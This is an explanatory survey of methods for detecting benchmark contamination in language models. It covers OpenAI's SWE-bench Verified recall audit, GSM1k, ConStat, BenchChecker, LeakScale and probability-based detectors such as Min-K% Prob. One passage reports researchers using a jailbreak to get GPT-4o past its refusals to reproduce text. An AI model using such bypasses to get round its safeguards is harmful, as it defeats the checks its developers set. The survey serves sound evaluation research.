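The transcript for GPT-5.2 concerns an issue in Django's login code, which made a needless database query when the username was missing. GPT-5 proposed a "SWE-bench Verified memory game". It gave the task's ID and part of the issue's title, and asked for the full sentence and the code change, with bonus points for the exact lines. GPT-5.2 completed the title correctly, named the right file and function, and proposed adding two lines:

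```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

These lines are identical to lines in the reference fix. GPT-5's hint mentioned the missing username but not the password, so GPT-5.2 supplied that detail itself.

OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines in the wrong place. Django's version first looks for the username under a different name, as on sites where people log in with an email address, and then runs these lines. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, so some valid logins would fail. It also described its answer as approximate. The transcript therefore shows partial recall at most, and a programmer familiar with Django might have written the same two lines from the hint.

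To test Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 chose a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Its prompt described the fix, which stopped an automatic conversion of certain arrays, and requested the file, the function, the relevant code and the comment above it. Claude gave all four correctly, including the two-line comment word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so Claude had reproduced old Astropy code that was public before the fix existed. The prompt had also revealed what the fix did. This is good evidence that Claude's training data included Astropy's source code, but weak evidence that it included the solution.

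The transcript for Gemini 3 Flash is much stronger evidence, because programming skill alone could not have produced Gemini's answer from the prompt. GPT-5 gave it only a task ID (the project's name and the number under which the developers submitted the fix) and asked for the full task and solution. Gemini correctly said that the problem was Django accepting usernames that end in a line break. Its summary was worded slightly differently from the original title, but it reproduced both changed lines of the fix exactly, along with the surrounding code and the correct line numbers.

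### How much the audit shows

A model's exact recall of a text does not show which document it learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages exactly. Some of these passages had near-copies or shorter fragments left in the data, while others followed predictable patterns, such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

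Django's fix appears in the project's public history, in later releases and in copies of SWE-bench, and Gemini could have learned it from any of them. Learning it from any of these sources counts as contamination, because the fix is the benchmark's answer. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would therefore not have prevented contamination.

OpenAI reports that all three models reproduced fixes or details of the problem statements for certain tasks. It does not say how many of the 500 tasks received a strong rating for each model, so the audit cannot show whether contamination affects a handful of tasks or most of the benchmark. It also reports no negative control, such as issues that developers fixed after the models' training cutoffs. Each model could give up to 7,500 replies, with 500 tasks and up to 15 turns per task. If hints, lucky guesses or lenient judging produced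 a false strong rating for one reply in 1,000, 7,500 replies would include seven or eight false cases. The second judge should catch some of them, but OpenAI does not give its error rate.

A failure to recover anything would show even less, because the model might refuse, GPT-5 might not find the right prompt, or the model might have learned enough from the fix to solve the task without being able to reproduce the fix.

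The audit also does not measure how much contamination raises a model's score. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they saw in training, but it publishes no figures for this. Measuring the effect requires a statistical comparison of scores, such as the one in *BenchChecker* (2026).

OpenAI also ran the same procedure on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This makes it less likely that the procedure itself generates strong cases, although SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer, so their fixes are probably harder to reproduce in full.

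OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks, not contamination. Models' pass rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Researchers working with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. Some tests were too strict or checked for unstated requirements, while others let incomplete fixes pass.

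### Later estimates for the same benchmark

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) reports the rates that OpenAI left out, but for a different group of models. Human experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and gave them to the model round by round, from general to specific, without any code. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced correct details that were not in the prompt. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and every model recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18% (at least 90 tasks).

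The 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which it can often infer from the issue. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested this by asking models which file needed fixing. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Much of the apparent recall of file names may therefore be good guessing or general familiarity with popular projects. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of recall, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with new issues either, and a capable programmer might also guess parts of a fix by the later rounds.

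Their main experiment did include new issues. They disguised the projects by consistently renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the issues, without changing what the software does. GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and three other models lost 6 to 14 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issues had little effect. On 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, its score stayed at 17.3% when the projects were disguised. This suggests that the model had benefited from familiar names in the older tasks. But it solved only 19 of the new tasks before they were disguised, so a proportional drop would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

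Some developers and benchmark makers now check models' solutions for signs of recall. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for signs of memorization and leaving the flagged tasks out of the headline scores. For its own coding benchmark, *SWE Atlas* compared successful solutions with the reference fixes and found too little similarity to suggest word-for-word recall. An outsider can do the same whenever the reference fixes are public, but the comparison cannot detect a model that remembers the idea behind a fix and writes its own code.

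### A comparison of four text-only methods

Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, included the negative control that OpenAI's audit lacks, although they tested ordinary text instead of benchmark questions. Their study appeared in April 2026 but covers six models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared four methods, all of which give the model a passage of about 500 characters or part of one:

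- **DE-COP** asks the model to pick the original passage from a list that also contains three paraphrases, much like the Data Contamination Quiz.
- **Name cloze** hides a proper name in the passage and asks the model to supply it.
- **Prefix probing** gives the first half of the passage and asks for the rest. It flags the passage if at least 20 tokens, slightly more than half the missing text, match in the right order.
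- **Familiarity ranking**, the researchers' own method, asks the model to rank the original, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage by how likely they are to come from the named source.

One dataset contained about 100 passages from arXiv papers posted in late 2020 and about 100 from papers posted between November 2024 and April 2025. The researchers assumed that the older papers were in the models' training data, and the newer ones appeared after the training cutoffs. The other dataset used 2020 and 2025 versions of about 200 Wikipedia articles. On both datasets, every AUC was between 0.42 and 0.57, so no method did much better than guessing.

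The table shows why for the scientific papers. The first number in each cell is the share of older passages that the method flagged, and the second is the share of newer passages it wrongly flagged.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE-COP | 22% / 26% | 75% / 69% | 92% / 82% |
| Name cloze | 40% / 30% | 61% / 50% | 64% / 60% |
| Familiarity ranking | 20% / 23% | 46% / 32% | 47% / 34% |
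| Prefix probing | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the DE-COP test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the original wording of 82% of passages from papers written after its training data ended, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model was evidently good at telling an author's wording from a paraphrase, so a correct answer was weak evidence about its training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed at about the level of guessing on both old and new passages. The Data Contamination Quiz may be less vulnerable to this problem because it changes only individual words, whereas the DE-COP paraphrases also changed the sentence structure. However, the quiz's low false-positive rates for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 may not hold for a stronger model.

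When prompted for the exact text in prefix probing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refused to continue the passages and offered summaries instead. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such refusals, but the models still did not reproduce the passages. On average, GPT-4o's continuations shared eight tokens with the older originals and six with the newer ones. The models had probably not memorized these passages word for word. The other three methods require only a name, a letter or a ranking, so copyright safeguards are less likely to block them, but a capable model can pass these three by reasoning.

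The researchers' best evidence of memorization came from a variation on name cloze in which they hid every proper name in a passage. All six models restored more names in the older papers than in the newer ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 46% of the names in the older papers and 36% in the newer ones. However, names in the papers from 2020 may also appear in many other documents the models had seen, while those in later papers may be new.

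These poor results are compatible with OpenAI's findings. Janicki and colleagues chose distinctive passages from papers that may have appeared in a model's training data only once, if at all. Django's code and popular benchmarks exist in many copies, and repetition makes memorization more likely. Janicki and colleagues also judged each passage separately. A gap like Claude's 92% against 82% would be stronger evidence across a whole benchmark, but the tester would need new questions whose original wording was just as easy to recognize.

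## Comparing scores on exposed and fresh questions: GSM1k and BenchChecker

A tester can also look for contamination using only a model's scores, without checking what it can recite. If a model does much better on a public benchmark than on new questions of equal difficulty, exposure to the public questions is a likely cause. The comparison needs only the model's answers, so any customer of a closed model can run it. The main difficulty is finding new questions that are no harder than the old ones.

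Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 public questions correctly and 850 of 1,000 new ones. The gap is 5 percentage points, but part of it may be luck in which questions ended up in each set. The standard error of the gap measures how much luck to expect:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The standard error is 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side of the difference, from 2.1 to 7.9 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. With the same scores but only 100 questions in each set, the interval would run from −4.1 to 14.1 points. Because that range includes zero, the test could not rule out chance.

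The interval does not account for a difference in difficulty between the old and new questions. If an unexposed model would score 3 points lower on the new questions, only 2 of the 5 points could come from exposure, and the interval would run from −0.9 to 4.9.

### How GSM1k copied GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took unusual care to match the difficulty of GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write, solve and check GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. The writers were not allowed to use language models.

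Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took about the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem with that number of steps. Other people solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a further quality check. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make problems harder for models, so the researchers dropped another 170 to match GSM8K more closely.

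They then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, scored about the same on both sets.

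The check with unexposed models is weak because the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set, too few problems to show which set is harder. The timed test used only about 60 solved problems per set. Together, the checks suggest that a large difference in difficulty is unlikely, but they could miss a difference of a few points.

### Which models did worse on GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models in 2024. The table gives the range of gaps reported in the final version of the study for six model families. A positive gap means the model did better on GSM8K.

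| Family | Models tested | GSM8K score minus GSM1k score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude 2.1 and 3 (Anthropic) | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini (Google) | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

The largest gap was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. In one-sided tests, 22 of the 63 models had a gap significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about three. Even models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6.3 points but still solved half of the new problems.

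Several of the strongest models scored slightly higher on GSM1k, which is consistent with the weak evidence from the timed test that the new problems are a little easier. If they are, the positive gaps are underestimates.

A single model's gap can depend heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. Llama 3 8B Instruct's gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from scoring 3 points lower on GSM8K than on GSM1k to scoring 6 points higher, as its GSM8K score rose from 19% to 76%. The 19% score probably reflects a grading program that marks answers in an unexpected format as wrong. The patterns by model family were similar under both prompts, so they are more trustworthy than any one model's figure.

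A model can have a small gap even if it was trained on the benchmark. Mistral Large was the only one of the ten Mistral models with no positive gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed GSM8K from only its largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a sufficiently strong model solves new problems of this kind as well as ones it has seen. The gap must also be small when a model answers nearly every question in both sets correctly.

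Fresh questions also become exposed over time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but they had to send the problems to the companies whose closed models they tested, and they promised to publish the set by June 2025.

### Inflated scores without proven exposure

To test whether memorization explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character that models assigned to GSM8K's test examples. Models that assigned the examples higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.03), where 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly. The study's abstract gives the same figure as the squared correlation. Unlike comparing benchmark scores, this check requires gray-box access that provides probabilities for supplied text.

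The exceptions show that exposure and inflation can occur separately. Llemma, a math model with published training data, had almost no gap, even though it gave GSM8K a high probability and its developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the data. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, at 7.2 points, but gave GSM8K a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on information about correct solutions through a reward model that grades steps of reasoning, even if the problems were never in the data.

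Developers can also inflate a score by training on many problems that resemble the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. A gap between scores on well-matched sets measures how much the public score overstates performance on new questions, but it does not prove that any of the benchmark was in the training data.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

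Some sources publish new problems every year, so testers don't have to write their own. If a model solves problems from before its training cutoff but fails on later ones, it may have learned the earlier ones from the web. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) cites an informal test from March 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

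Later problems may be harder, so Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often each one appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model learned solutions from the web, it should do better on problems with many mentions, but only if those problems are older than its training cutoff. Rising difficulty would lower scores on later problems but would not necessarily remove the relationship between scores and mentions. The analysis also accounted for Codeforces' difficulty ratings.

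GPT-4 fitted the pattern. On 6,738 problems from before its September 2021 cutoff, the odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions. On 1,378 later problems, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose odds rose by 2.5% per unit on problems from before the cutoff and 1.4% on later ones, with overlapping intervals. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles for programmers, neither model solved any of the later problems, so the researchers could not tell whether mentions were still associated with success.

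Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor may affect both exposure and performance. GPT-4's training also included a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff, which would reduce the apparent difference between the two periods.

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) applied the idea to whole datasets. GPT-3 models and several open-weight models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones, even after an adjustment for difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. But datasets can differ in many ways besides their release dates.

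Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, found that code models did not necessarily do worse on code written after their training cutoffs and sometimes did better. Newer code can be easier, or closely resemble older code. Researchers therefore cannot use age as a proxy for exposure without checking that the old and new items are otherwise alike. This problem also affects many membership-inference experiments.

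### ConStat: using other models to correct for difficulty

*ConStat* does not need a new test of exactly the same difficulty. It uses the scores of other models to work out how much harder or easier the new test is. The method has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a reference benchmark, which may contain reworded copies of the original questions, new questions of the same type, or questions from another test of the same skill.
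2. A group of reference models takes both tests. The study used about 20.
3. The tester pairs the lowest score on one test with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then fits a smooth curve H through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original.
4. The tester compares the suspect model's actual score on the original with the expected one.

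In symbols, if S(M) is model M's score on the original benchmark and S_ref(M) its score on the reference benchmark, the estimated inflation is:

$$\delta = S(M) - H\left(S_{ref}(M)\right)$$

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 72% on the original, which is harder. The curve shows that a model with that reference score should get only 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Comparing the two scores directly would give 12. To check whether luck could explain a result, the method repeats the calculation on random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

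The researchers tested this on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on half of a benchmark, in its original or reworded form. They used the other half to measure the true inflation. With new questions as the reference, *ConStat* detected 60 of the 61 models, and its estimates followed the true values closely (r² = 0.94). With reworded questions, it detected 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording. For the models it detected on GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. Models apply some of what they learn from a leaked question to its reworded copy, so reworded questions are not a fully clean reference.

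The result also depends on the choice of reference benchmark. When researchers used MathQA, another math test, as the reference, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect that the format caused this large gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required an immediate choice among options. With new GSM8K-style questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated that Mistral 7B's score was inflated by 8 points. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gaps with GSM1k, 6 points for Phi-2 and less than 3 for Mistral 7B.

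Because *ConStat* corrects for difficulty using reference models, it can detect only inflation beyond what is normal among them. If all the reference models have learned from GSM8K, the curve includes their shared advantage, so the estimate leaves it out.

### BenchChecker: finding the clean tasks in a benchmark

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found models that could reproduce parts of the benchmark, but did not measure the effect on their scores. *BenchChecker* tries to measure this effect without new tasks, by finding benchmark tasks that a model probably did not see. It assumes that developers train models on recent copies of software projects. If an old fix is still part of the project at the training cutoff, a model trained on a copy from that time has seen the fix.

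| Step | What it establishes | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository test | Whether the model trained on the project | Text output | The project's code, a collection of other code and a small open-weight model |
| Fix test | Whether the fix was still in the project at the cutoff | None | The project's history, the reference fix, its tests and the cutoff date |
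| Score comparison | Whether the model does worse on the clean tasks | None, if results for each task are public | The list of tasks the model solved |

For the repository test, the tester gives the model the start of a code snippet and checks whether any of its replies contains a particular word that comes next. The snippet should recur within the project, but the word should be rare in other projects and hard to predict from the context. The small open-weight model estimates how predictable the word is. A binomial test then compares the number of hits with the number expected for an unseen project:

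$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

Here n is the number of snippets, k is the number of hits, and P₀ is the hit rate for projects the model has not seen. If P₀ is 10% and the model gets six hits in 20 snippets, the p-value is 0.011. The actual procedure gives more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words. The researchers set P₀ separately for each commercial model, using projects created after its cutoff as negative controls. The test treats the snippets as independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project, so the researchers removed near-duplicates.

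The fix test does not query the model. A program searches for the reference fix in the project as it stood at the model's cutoff, allowing for small changes. If the comparison is inconclusive, the program puts the project's later code in place of the fix and runs the benchmark's tests. If the code passes, the task counts as contaminated. When a developer did not publish a cutoff, the researchers assumed a date three months before the model's release.

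The method was tested on three code models and The Stack v2, a public collection of training code. Across six benchmarks, its AUC was around 0.9 and its false-positive rate was about 10% or less. Methods that use log-probabilities mostly did little better than guessing.

They then analyzed 159 public leaderboard submissions up to October 2025, 123 for SWE-bench Verified and 36 for the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. Each submission combines a model with software that lets it work as an agent. The repository test flagged every project in both benchmarks for every closed model, so only the fix test separated contaminated tasks from clean ones. That test depends on dates and project histories, not on the model's behavior.

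Scores on the clean tasks were lower. The table shows four submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The last column is recalculated from the study's counts and gives each difficulty level the same weight as in the full benchmark.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% (17 of 132) | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) | 67.7% |
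| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% (122 of 174) | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) | 77.6% |

The adjustment matters because the clean tasks are harder on average. Tasks that would take a software engineer one to four hours make up 14% of Doubao-Seed's clean tasks, compared with 8% of all tasks. The adjustment reduces Doubao-Seed's drop from about 4 points to 1, and removes roughly half of the drop for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

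The study also reports results for each difficulty level, which largely avoids this problem. Its main finding is that all of the top ten submissions scored more than 20% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks in the one-to-four-hour group than on all tasks in that group. Doubao-Seed, for example, fell from 45% to 36%. But the group has only 42 tasks. Doubao-Seed solved 10 of the 17 contaminated tasks and 9 of the 25 clean ones, and a 95% interval for the difference between these two rates runs from about −7 to 53 percentage points. The agreement among the ten submissions adds little evidence, because they attempted the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models.

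On Multi-SWE-bench, the top ten submissions had solve rates 10% to 56% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks than on the full set. Llama 4 had the largest drop, solving 20 of all 128 tasks but only 4 of the 58 clean ones.

Most of the fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all the leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later, so most of the "clean" fixes existed well before the cutoff. They count as clean because the projects' developers had since removed or rewritten the code. A model could still have learned them from older releases or copies of the benchmark, in which case the drop understates the effect of exposure. But code that developers later rewrote may be unusually difficult to repair, which would make the drop overstate the effect.

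### LeakScale: how much exposure raises a score

An experimenter who controls exposure can avoid differences in difficulty by testing the same task with and without exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 small programming tasks in SQL and Python. Each task offers four possible values for a missing part of the program. The correct value was chosen arbitrarily and appears only in the training data, so a model that has not seen it should score 25%, regardless of skill.

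Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so every task had one version that had seen its answer and one that had not. The models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, as expected. The table shows how many percentage points exposure to the answers added, both on the original tasks and on copies that were reworded or had renamed tables and data fields.

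| Model and language | Original tasks | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All 12 of the 95% intervals exclude zero, so exposure raised the scores. But the sizes of the increases are specific to this experiment. The training data contained 64 records of each answer, and Singh applied the fine-tuning at 28% to 44% of full strength. A real benchmark may appear in a model's training data only a few times, and a capable model can solve many of the benchmark's questions without having seen them. An auditor therefore cannot correct a commercial model's score by subtracting 3 to 11 points.

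The results for reworded tasks are more directly useful to an auditor. Gemma's advantage on the SQL tasks barely changed when Singh reworded them, so an auditor who compared scores on the original and reworded tasks would have detected less than half a point of the nearly 11-point inflation. Testing on entirely new tasks, each with its own arbitrary answer, would have revealed all of it.

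## Reading token probabilities: Min-K% Prob and its successors

A gap between scores on old and new questions can have causes other than exposure. A tester who can get probabilities for supplied text can instead look for signs that the model was trained on the benchmark's wording. Training raises the probability a model gives to each token of its training text, so text from the training data should get higher probabilities than text the model was not trained on.

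The most useful tokens are details that the writer chose freely, like the lemons in the earlier example. An unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. If the text was in the training data, training should have raised the probability of even those tokens.

### How Min-K% Prob scores a text

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a detector called Min-K% Prob. It keeps only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

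$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } K\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Here E is the number of tokens kept. The researchers tried values of K from 10 to 50 on separate validation data and chose 20. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

The table gives invented probabilities for the ten tokens after "Mirela" in the earlier question about lemons.

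| Token | Model that has not seen the question | Model that has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| packs | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| crates | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| with | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| lemons | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| each | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| gives | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| away | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With K at 20, the method keeps two of the ten tokens, "18" and "packs" for both models. The unseen question scores (ln 0.02 + ln 0.05) / 2 = −3.45, and the seen one scores (ln 0.20 + ln 0.25) / 2 = −1.50. A threshold of −2.5 would separate them. The average over all ten tokens differs less, by about 1.2 instead of 2.

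### What Min-K%++ and DC-PDD correct

A probability of 0.20 can mean that a token was the model's first choice or that the model strongly preferred another. Min-K% Prob treats the two cases alike. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, correct this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position:

$$s(x_t) = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average log-probability of the possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and σ is the standard deviation. The method then averages the lowest K% of these scores.

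Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.20. If the other nine share the rest equally, at about 0.09 each, the actual token is the most likely one and Min-K%++ gives it a score of +2.0. If one other token has almost all of the remaining 80%, the actual token's score is −2.0. Min-K% Prob would use −1.61, the natural log of 0.20, in both cases.

Another fault is that Min-K% Prob can mistake plain writing for training text, because models give common words high probabilities everywhere. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an unseen text containing words like "boys" and "great", which scores −0.88, and a training text containing "erudite" and "conundrum", which scores −2.94. Their method, DC-PDD, adjusts for how common each token is:

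$$\alpha_i = \min\left(a,\; -p(x_i)\,\log f(x_i)\right)$$

Here p is the model's probability for the token, f is the token's frequency in a large public collection of text, and a is a cap that stops a few tokens from dominating the score. The final score averages α over the first occurrence of each token, since repeated tokens are easy to predict. Without the cap, a token with probability 0.20 would contribute 0.92 if it made up one in 100 tokens of that collection, and 2.76 if it made up one in a million.

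At the recommended cap of 0.01, both of these tokens would contribute 0.01, and only tokens with probabilities below about 0.2% would lower the score. In a test on GPT-3, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the cap, and the headline result used the cap that scored best. Min-K% Prob reached 0.64 on the same test.

DC-PDD needs only the probability of the actual next token at each position, while Min-K%++ needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which GPT-3's interface did not return.

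### Early results on WikiMIA

To test Min-K% Prob, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. It contains 394 articles from before 2017, which many models had probably trained on (members), and 394 created after January 1, 2023, too late for the tested models to have trained on them (non-members). They cut the articles to between 32 and 256 words and also made paraphrased versions.

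Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. Min-K%++ later improved on Min-K% Prob by 6.2 to 10.5 percentage points. DC-PDD did about as well as Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA and better on a set of Chinese patents. On the patents, DC-PDD had AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.70 on two models, while Min-K% Prob had 0.64 on both.

Shi and colleagues also applied Min-K% Prob to excerpts from books. It separated books that GPT-3 had probably seen from books first published in 2023 with an AUC of 0.88. With a threshold from that test, it flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 of 100 copyrighted books. These results seemed to show that an outsider could tell whether a text was in the pretraining data from probabilities alone.

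### How dates produced the early results

The members and non-members in WikiMIA differ in age as well as in exposure, and age alone can produce a high AUC:

1. The tester uses old articles as members and new ones as non-members.
2. The new articles mention recent years, people and events.
3. A model trained before those events finds such words unlikely in any text, whether or not it has seen similar articles.
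4. The detector takes the low probabilities as evidence that the article was not in the training data.
5. The classification is correct, but the detector would have made the same distinction if the model had never seen the old articles either.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested Min-K% Prob on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They kept WikiMIA's new articles but replaced its old ones with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out validation set. The models had trained on neither group, so a membership detector should have had an AUC of about 0.5. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.7, about the same as on the original test.

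Other researchers separated the groups without using a language model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. On WikiMIA it had an AUC of 0.99, and its most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried an even simpler rule: classify a text as a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023. The table compares methods by how many WikiMIA members they found at a 5% false-positive rate.

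| Method | Does it query the language model? | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K%++, the best published result | Yes | 43.2% |
| Latest date mentioned in the text | No | 52.3% |
| Word-count classifier | No | 94.7% |

Features other than explicit dates can also distinguish older texts from newer ones. Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on the book excerpts that Shi and colleagues used, partly because the older and newer books formatted contractions such as "didn't" differently. In another dataset, the researchers had matched the books by original publication year, but the website that hosted them had changed its standard introductory text. Das and colleagues found that even scientific papers from adjacent months differ. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting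 term used for a conference with a March deadline.

A detector may still pick up some real evidence of exposure in these tests, but the AUC cannot show how much. An auditor has the same problem when comparing an old benchmark with recently written questions.

### Results with matched texts

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the date problem by taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They tested five methods, including perplexity and Min-K% Prob, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC was below 0.6 in every domain except GitHub code.

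For the largest model, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.52 on Wikipedia articles. Replacing the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later raised the AUC to 0.72. The model and the members stayed the same, so the change in non-members accounts for the entire increase.

Even the GitHub result may not reflect exposure. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.68 there, and the word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues had the same AUC on data prepared in the same way. Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and because so much code is repeated, the remaining non-members were unusual.

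The researchers suggest two main reasons for the poor results:

- **Little repetition.** Developers usually train on most of the data only about once, and the data is so large that a single text has little effect on the model. In a separate experiment, detection improved as models made more passes over the same data.
- **Overlapping text.** Unseen documents contain many phrases that also occur in the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles did, and about three-quarters of those in GitHub code.

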